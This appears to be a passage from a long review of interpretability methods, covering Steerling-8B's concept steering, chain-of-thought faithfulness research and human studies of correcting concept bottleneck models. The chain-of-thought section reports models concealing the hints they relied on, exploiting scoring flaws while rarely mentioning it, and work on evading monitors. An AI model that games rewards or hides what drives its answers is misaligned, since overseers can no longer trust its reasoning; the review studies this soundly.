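| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
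| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The company says the base model performs within about 10 per cent of its peers on average. The instruction version, which people would talk to, scores 18 to 22 points below the three strongest models in the table, all of which are small and dated.

The table can't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. A fairer test is to train the same network with and without a concept layer. Ismail and colleagues did this with two kinds of language model, at three sizes each, and found almost identical learning curves on five benchmarks. A larger study by Madsen and colleagues found a small loss in performance that stayed the same as computing power increased. The concept layer therefore probably explains little of the gap, though nobody has run the comparison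 at 8 billion parameters.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) states that larger models separate concepts more cleanly. All four of the company's measures improve with computing power. But training directly rewards three of them, so the trend shows that larger models get better at what Guide Labs trains them to do. It doesn't show whether people understand those models better.

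### Turning concepts up and down

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes removing a concept from Steerling-8B by setting the concept's value and recomputing the output. To strengthen a concept, the company instead adds the concept's direction to the transformer's internal state at several earlier layers. This can affect everything the later layers compute, including other concepts and the residual, so the user can no longer use the exact sum to predict what will change.

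Removal has a complication too. A concept raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, and subtracting it reverses both effects. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept about publishing, words such as "ISBN" became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" became more likely. They now subtract only the positive contributions:

new score = old score − s × max(0, concept's contribution),

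where s sets the strength. If a concept adds 2 to "ISBN" and −1 to "problem", plain subtraction with s = 3 changes the two scores by −6 and +3, while the revised rule changes them by −6 and 0.

Guide Labs tested strengthening on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The researchers combined the two with a harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low.

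| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Strengthening the concept | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Strengthening it after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, about a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength, because the model had not been trained on such edits. Training with edits helped, but the result only matched what a plain request had achieved on the earlier version of the model. A concept layer may still be useful when a prompt is designed to produce output that the operator wants to prevent. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding the concepts behind a harmful output and suppressing them, for example when a prompt leads the model to give instructions for explosives.

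### Guide Labs' claims about Clarity

In June 2026, the company opened Clarity, its chat service for Steerling-8B, to invited users. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes it as "the first inherently interpretable AI platform". A user can click on part of a reply to see the concepts behind it, then strengthen or suppress a concept and compare the new reply with the original. In one demonstration, a question about African fauna produced a reply about land animals, and strengthening the concept "Marine Sea Life" added fish.

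In another example, the model described a computer scientist as male. Suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral, and Plant and Guo write that this gives more confidence in using the chatbot to support hiring. One reworded description is very weak evidence for that, because a system can avoid gendered words and still rank men higher. A user also couldn't tell from the label "Person-Role Nouns" that suppressing it would affect gender. The announcement includes no measurements.

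Clarity also shows passages from the training data that resemble the reply. The release announcement for Steerling-8B describes these passages as the data that drove the output, but Madsen and colleagues report only similarity and explicitly make no claim that a passage influenced the reply.

Even if every label were accurate, most of these concepts would give a user little to correct, because they only name topics. In the knee model, a user could correct "bone spur" if the patient didn't have one. But when Steerling-8B writes that a medicine is safe at ten times the proper dose, a concept such as "pharmacology" can still be right, because the error is in a statement about the dose, which a list of active topics doesn't include.

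### Changing a written step

A language model's written reasoning contains statements that a researcher can edit to test whether the model uses them. Suppose a model is asked how many eggs are left when a shop has three boxes of 12 and five eggs break. It might write "3 × 12 = 36" and then "36 − 5 = 31". The researcher can change 36 to 26 in the first step and let the model continue from there. If the answer becomes 21, it depended on that step. The researcher can also delete the step or replace it with meaningless text of the same length.

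An unchanged answer of 31 is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the error and recalculated from the question, which is a strength. This test can't distinguish between the two. A useful correction also does the opposite of this test by replacing a wrong step with a right one.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether an early language model's answers depended on the reasoning it wrote out. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with filler. On three of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing out the reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with more than 60 per cent on a set of algebra problems. Filler text didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come from the extra computing time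 alone. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning, perhaps because they could already answer the easier questions without it.

### Splitting a question into sub-questions

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answer depend more on its reasoning steps. For instance, a model could split "Was the composer of this opera alive when the telephone was invented?" into questions about who composed the opera, when the composer died and when the telephone was invented. In the strictest version of the method, the model answered each sub-question in a separate session and then combined the answers.

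The separation works much like the wiring of a DisCoCirc diagram. A session asked only for the date of the telephone can't adjust its reply to suit a conclusion about the composer, because it has no information about the composer. A person can also replace one sub-answer and rerun only the last step. In the experiments, cutting or corrupting the steps changed the answers more often than doing the same to ordinary written reasoning. The strict version lost some of the accuracy gained from ordinary reasoning.

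However, the session that combines the answers also receives the original question, so it can still answer from memory and ignore a corrected date. This is like a knee model in which f receives the x-ray as well as the concepts.

### Reasoning models in 2025

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of six settings they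 mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

Users can correct a wrong step in a model's written reasoning by editing it, but if the model relied on a hint that the reasoning doesn't mention, such as a professor's opinion, they have no line to edit or delete.

These figures depend on the hints being easy to use. A model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the hints harder to use by requiring some calculation, and the written reasoning became much more revealing. The steps are therefore more likely to matter when the model can't reach the answer without them.

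Open contradictions seem rarer without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Some models repeatedly gave the same answer to both and justified it plausibly each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The test detects only contradictions, so a model can pass it and still omit from its stated reasoning what influenced its answer.

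Within a long piece of reasoning, few steps may matter individually. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scored each step from 0 to 1 by how much the model's confidence in its answer changed when that step was disturbed. On competition mathematics problems, an average of only 2.3 per cent of a Qwen-2.5 model's steps scored at least 0.7. The other steps may still be useful, since several may support the same conclusion, but a person who corrects one step often shouldn't expect the answer to change.

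Who writes the correction may also matter. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences inserted by hand with alternatives the model itself had produced at the same point. In decisions such as whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario, the handwritten edits had small and unstable effects by comparison. People's corrections are handwritten edits, so this could be a serious limitation. All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may differ for later models.

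### Guaranteed influence or free expression

Concepts and written reasoning have nearly opposite weaknesses as intermediate steps. A concept in Steerling-8B enters the sum that determines the next token, so its direct effect on that sum is known exactly. But developers fix the concept vocabulary before training, and it consists mostly of topics and comes at the end of a large network that remains unlabelled. A sentence of written reasoning can state a dose, a date or a doubt that no developer foresaw, and any reader can rewrite it. But researchers have to measure its influence on the answer case by case.

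Written steps are the more promising of the two for correcting a particular mistake, because a user first needs a place where the mistake is stated. Splitting the question helps most when the last session gets the sub-answers and as little else as possible. If the rule for combining the sub-answers is simple, such as comparing two dates, a developer could also have ordinary software apply it. The software would then be certain to use the corrected value, but this works only if someone can write down the final step in advance.

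## Experiments in which people inspect and correct

Scripts or researchers made nearly all the corrections described so far. Software made the edits behind the gains of 12 to 14 percentage points that Cagliyan and colleagues attribute to "human intervention", and behind the figures that Shi and colleagues report under the same term. A few studies have tested what happens when people read or change the intermediate steps, and they found smaller benefits that depended on the task.

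### Predicting when a modular network will fail

*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) tested on people whether a modular network was interpretable, at a time when researchers often made that claim without such a test. The network answered questions about computer-generated scenes and, at each step, displayed the name of the module in use, the part of the image it selected and the words of the question it relied on. The study compared it with MAC, which also works in steps and highlights parts of the image and question, but has no named modules.

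People rated how clearly they understood the steps on a scale from 1 to 4. In a second test, they saw the steps without the final answer and predicted whether the network would answer the question correctly. The network was correct in half the cases, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Network | Clarity (1 to 4) | Successes and failures predicted correctly | Network's own accuracy |
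|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, trained on expert module sequences | 3.47 | 54.5% (± 6.9) | 96.5% |
| Modular, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5% (± 6.7) | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% (± 6.9) | 98.9% |

Named modules made the steps seem much clearer to people but did little to improve their predictions. People predicted clearly better than guessing only with the second network, and even its lead over MAC could be chance, since the margins of error suggest only about 200 judgements per network.

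People rated the first network clearest but were worst at predicting its failures. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to display the sequence an expert would choose while solving the problem in some other way. Subramanian and colleagues later found a similar mismatch in modules that performed each other's tasks. People can therefore rate a network as clear because its steps look sensible, even when those steps don't help them predict its errors.

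### Doctors and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people change the values of a model's concepts, whereas people in the previous experiment could only watch. Twelve consultant and trainee doctors with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs and decided whether the patient had a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model suggested a diagnosis and showed 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider from 0 to 1. When a doctor moved a slider, the model updated its diagnosis. Half the doctors also saw saliency maps.

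Seven of the twelve doctors moved a slider, and two of them made almost 60 of the 93 changes. Only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Doctors who made changes got 78.6 per cent of the diagnoses right, and those who made none got 78.0 per cent. Both groups did better than the model alone, which diagnosed about 70 per cent of the photographs correctly. But no doctor worked without the model, so the study can't show whether it helped them.

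Furby and colleagues argue that changing concepts helped doctors trust the model to the right degree. In the 88 cases where a doctor changed nothing, the doctor and model agreed 81.8 per cent of the time, which is more often than the model was right overall. In the 32 cases where a doctor changed concepts, the doctor agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6 per cent of the time. But the doctors chose when to make changes, and they may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

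The researchers also report that agreement in those 32 cases rose to 78.1 per cent after the changes. This figure counts a case as agreement if the doctor agreed with any diagnosis the model gave at any point. Because there are only two possible diagnoses, a doctor who makes the model switch will always agree with one of them. Agreement with the model's last diagnosis was 65.6 per cent, the same as at the start.

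In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The model's concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Furby and colleagues compared each move with a published strategy guide. Half the players had an accurate model, and the rest had one that often misread the cards because the researchers had trained it on a deck with differently designed aces and sevens.

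Seeing the concepts helped players choose the best move. With the accurate model, players who saw fixed concepts did so 91.0 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for those who saw only the recommended move. With the inaccurate model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 per cent. Adding sliders brought no significant further gain, and only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them.

Among players with sliders but no saliency maps, those who used the sliders on the inaccurate model scored 84.3 per cent, and those who didn't scored 75.7 per cent. With the accurate model, those who used the sliders scored slightly lower than those who didn't, 83.8 against 86.6 per cent. This pattern is plausible because an accurate model leaves little to correct, but each group had only 13 people.

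Many of the changes were not corrections. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if the person set a concept only once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. By that measure, 48 of the 93 changes in the skin study and 83 of the 243 in the blackjack study were corrections. In the other cases, people often seemed to be testing how the model would react. This can teach a user how a model works, but it also means that people sometimes set concepts to wrong values on purpose.

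In the skin study and with the inaccurate blackjack model, people's changes mostly left the concept values at least as accurate as before. But the skin model's own diagnoses mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the doctors relied on different concepts. Another possible reason is that the part of the model that computes the diagnosis had adapted to the concept predictor's usual errors, as can happen in simulated corrections.

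Players' reports of their own understanding were unreliable. On a questionnaire about the quality of the explanations, players who saw only the accurate model's recommended moves gave an average score of 0.74 out of 1, the same as some groups that had both concepts and sliders.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with far more people, 705 after exclusions, and separated the effects of seeing the model's answer, seeing its concepts and being able to change them. Some participants worked alone, while others saw only the model's answer, the answer with six concepts, or the answer with six concepts they could switch on and off.

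In the first study, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, 342 people looked at photographs of two kinds of sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Each person classified ten items without learning whether any answer was right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of them.

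| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The model alone would have scored 80 per cent in both studies, so people with the full tool beat it by about 3 points.

In the email study, every kind of support helped, and the three kinds did not differ significantly overall. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts classified 68 per cent of the emails correctly, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the model's answer, a barely statistically significant difference. When the model was right, the overall figures imply that both groups classified about 87 per cent correctly. The concepts therefore seem to have helped people reject wrong answers without making them doubt the right ones.

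Being able to change the concepts did not make participants more accurate. They made an average of about seven changes each over the ten emails, and were right 82 per cent of the time on emails where they had changed a concept and 83 per cent on the others. Participants were instructed to adjust any concept they disagreed with, but 31 of the 87 in this group never changed one.

In the sparrow study, by contrast, people who saw only the model's answer did not do significantly better than people working unaided. Both groups shown concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, but not significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. The benefit came from birds that the model classified correctly, where people's accuracy was 74 per cent without help, 85 per cent with the answer alone, and about 90 per cent with either kind of concept.

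On the birds that the model got wrong, people with changeable concepts scored 60 per cent. Bogani and colleagues don't give the other groups' scores in the text, but rough estimates from the averages are about 69 per cent for people without help, 55 per cent for those who saw the answer and 50 per cent for those with fixed concepts. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the estimates suggest that fixed concepts did not protect people from the model's errors as they had in the email study.

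### When changing concepts helped

Participants in the sparrow study were right about 88 per cent of the birds for which they changed at least one concept, and 79 per cent of the others. When Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 of 86 people who never changed anything, the group's accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The group's advantage over people who saw just the answer was significant only after this exclusion, with a p value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks are most likely to help when a task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people use the controls.

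That exclusion weakens the comparison because people who click may be more careful in general, and the group that saw only the answer still included its careless members. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion in the email study did not bring a comparable improvement. But their statistical tables show a shift in the same direction. Compared with seeing only the answer, having changeable concepts multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 1.15 before the exclusion and 1.41 after it, though neither effect was significant. A fairer test would randomly assign some people to review every concept before they decide.

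The evidence for the other two conditions comes from comparing studies that differ in several ways. Sparrows were less familiar than emails, their concepts were easier to identify, and they appeared in pictures rather than text. The experiments can't show which of these differences mattered.

The sparrow study also lost 38 per cent of its participants, mostly because they failed attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the group without help. The unaided participants who remained were probably unusually attentive, which would make the model's benefit look too small. The results were similar when Bogani and colleagues analysed only the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned entirely at random.

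### How many concepts people will read

Six concepts is few for such a model. The usual bird models have 112, and Steerling-8B can use up to 160 for each token. Bogani and colleagues kept the number low because of an earlier experiment with 125 people recruited online, reported in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Each person marked which concepts on a list were present in ten photographs of scenes. Software used these marks to score four possible scene types, such as "bedroom". Another group saw no concepts and had to guess the model's answer from example images.

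| Explanation | Typical time per photograph | Present concepts that people recognised | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

When the list of concepts was longer, people spent more time on each photograph but less on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight. They also missed more of the concepts that were in the photograph. Even at 1.4 seconds each, checking 112 concepts would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph.

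These mistakes made participants' predictions much less accurate. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct marks would lead to the model's answer, so marking every concept correctly would have given a score of 100 per cent. Participants scored about 64 per cent, hardly better than people who had only looked at examples.

The researchers also asked people to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts and showed them how much more of the model's behaviour the longer ones explained. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent chose 64. The researchers recommend showing fewer than 32. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer searching for a fault might accept longer explanations.

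This limit applies to how many concepts a person can use at once, not to how many a model can contain. Tull and colleagues hold that size doesn't make a model less interpretable. Software could help by selecting a few relevant concepts for each case, but the user then depends on it to include the concept that needs correcting.

### Studies with clinicians

Doctors have more reason than online volunteers to study an explanation closely. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging systems. Heatmaps and other methods that score parts of the input appeared in 37 of the studies, and concept-based explanations appeared in only six. About 65 per cent of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers judged about 60 per cent of all 51 to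 have a high risk of bias.

Three studies of prostate MRI scans come closest to a comparison between types of explanation. Gulum and colleagues tested methods that highlight parts of the scan in two studies, each with ten participants. Radiologists did not find more lesions with these methods in the first study, and in the second they rated the methods poorly, mainly because they often highlighted the wrong place. Hamm and colleagues gave seven radiologists interactive explanations based on concepts, and reported better understanding, more trust and more accurate scores on the scale that radiologists use to rate suspicious areas.

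The results fit the idea that doctors benefit from explanations in their own vocabulary. However, these were separate studies with different designs, and the one with a positive result was the smallest. Ud Din and colleagues rate every study with fewer than ten clinicians, including this one, at high risk of bias.

In the largest study of concepts in the review, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful in about 75 per cent of cases. The explanations were based on anatomical landmarks and image quality. Usefulness ratings can mislead, though. In another study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often understood the output of AI systems less well than they thought.

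An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons shows why studies need to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. Working alone, the surgeons graded brain tumours correctly in 82.5 per cent of cases. This rose to 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map. The map therefore added less than 1 point, which was not statistically significant. A study that compared only the first and last figures would have attributed the full 6-point gain to the map.

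### Removing misleading concepts from a model

People can remove a concept that the model should never use, instead of correcting one case at a time. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested this with six computer science graduate students. They presented the method, CBDebug, at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference.

One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where waterbirds usually appear in front of water. Another was to tell cats from dogs when the indoor or outdoor setting was misleading. The students looked through each model's concepts and marked those unrelated to the animal, such as "beach" or "bamboo". Models of one type used typical pieces of images as concepts and had roughly 100 to 200 of them, while those of the other type used words and had 10 to 30.

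Deleting these concepts is not enough, because a model retrained on the same images can learn a new shortcut from remaining concepts that carry the same information. In one case, the word model replaced deleted background concepts with "water". CBDebug therefore uses the deleted concepts to find the images in which the shortcut fails, and gives those images more weight in retraining.

To do so, CBDebug shuffles the animal labels, which breaks their link with the background. It then trains a classifier to tell real pairs of background and label from shuffled ones. If q is the probability that a pair came from the shuffled set, its weight is

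weight = q / (1 − q).

Suppose 45 of 50 waterbirds appear in front of water and 5 in front of land, while landbirds show the reverse pattern. In the shuffled set, 25 waterbirds would appear in front of each background. For a waterbird on land, q is 25 / (25 + 5), or 0.83, and the weight is 5. For a waterbird on water, q is 25 / (25 + 45), or 0.36, and the weight is 0.56. The 5 unusual images together now count as much as the 45 usual ones, so the background no longer helps identify the bird. CBDebug also adds pieces of the misleading backgrounds to some of the usual images without changing their labels.

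The table shows accuracy for whichever group of images each model handled worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Method | Birds, image concepts | Birds, word concepts | Cats and dogs, image concepts | Cats and dogs, word concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% | 52.4% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% | 55.0% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% | 53.3% | 84.4% |
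| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% | 57.3% | 89.3% |

Removal alone made both word models worse, probably because they had few other concepts to use. A person can therefore correctly identify a misleading concept and still harm the model by deleting it. CBDebug improved the worst result in all four cases, although its results for birds with word concepts varied widely between sessions.

The results depended little on having people choose the misleading words. When Enouen and Galhotra had GPT-3.5, an early language model, choose them instead, CBDebug reached 58.3 per cent on birds and 87.5 per cent on cats and dogs, about the same as with the students. The task was also easier than finding an unknown fault, because the researchers had put likely misleading words in the lists and told the students so. A doctor who knows that a certain scanner is used mainly for very ill patients might contribute something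 a language model could not, but the experiment didn't test this.

These repairs can lower average accuracy, which some users may not accept. When the model had to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, CBDebug with GPT-3.5 raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent, but average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent.

### Why people gain less than scripts

The people in Bogani's studies missed most of the errors that a script would have corrected. They changed 22 per cent of the wrong concept values in emails and 33 per cent of those in sparrow photographs. They also changed 9 per cent of the correct values in emails and 5 per cent of those in the photographs.

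Right values usually outnumber wrong ones, so even the low percentages in the second pair can mean many changes to correct values. At these rates, in 100 emails with one of the six concepts wrong in each, people would repair 22 errors and change 45 correct values. In 100 sparrow photographs with one error each, they would repair 33 errors and change 25 correct values. People probably made some of these changes as experiments and later undid them. Even so, the calculation may help explain why changing concepts was associated with better decisions about sparrows but not about emails.

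Some of the "correct" values may also have been wrong. Language models had labelled the concepts in the emails, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a message has an "operational tone". When two of the researchers independently labelled the items used in the studies, they agreed on 90 per cent of the concepts for sparrows but only 74 per cent for emails. The students who tested CBDebug agreed even less about which words were misleading, with average agreement of 51 per cent for birds and 45 per cent for cats and dogs. Simulated corrections don't reflect this disagreement because the dataset has one answer for each concept.

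Corrections should be more reliable when users know the right value better than anyone else. People usually know which subjects they want to read about, for example, whereas they can be wrong about a bird's chest. Furby and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mysore and colleagues in which people edited the concepts in their own profiles to get better reading recommendations. Accuracy rose by 20 to 47 per cent relative to the original profiles.

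Correcting a model also takes effort. Between a third and a half of the people who could change concepts in the skin and Bogani studies never did, and in the blackjack study more than half never did. This may be sensible, because someone who notices that a sparrow has a striped chest can choose the right species without correcting the model first. A correction helps that person only if the model's new answer adds something they couldn't have worked out themselves. Simulations measure whether the model's answer improves, so they can show large gains that would make no difference to a person who had already seen the mistake.

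Finally, seeing a model's concepts may lead people to trust it more than they should. Ud Din and colleagues review a study of six clinicians in which explanations based on concepts and typical examples increased confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. They also describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Heatmaps, with or without numerical descriptions of the image, did not stop the radiologists from relying too much on wrong suggestions.

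Visible errors can cause the opposite problem by making people doubt correct answers. In the sparrow study, people who couldn't change the concepts seemed less likely to accept a correct answer when more of its concepts were wrong, a tendency that didn't appear among people who could change them. The analysis was exploratory and no photograph had more than two concept errors, but it suggests a benefit of correction that simulations can't measure. Someone who can fix a wrong concept and see that the answer stays the same has a reason to keep trusting that answer.
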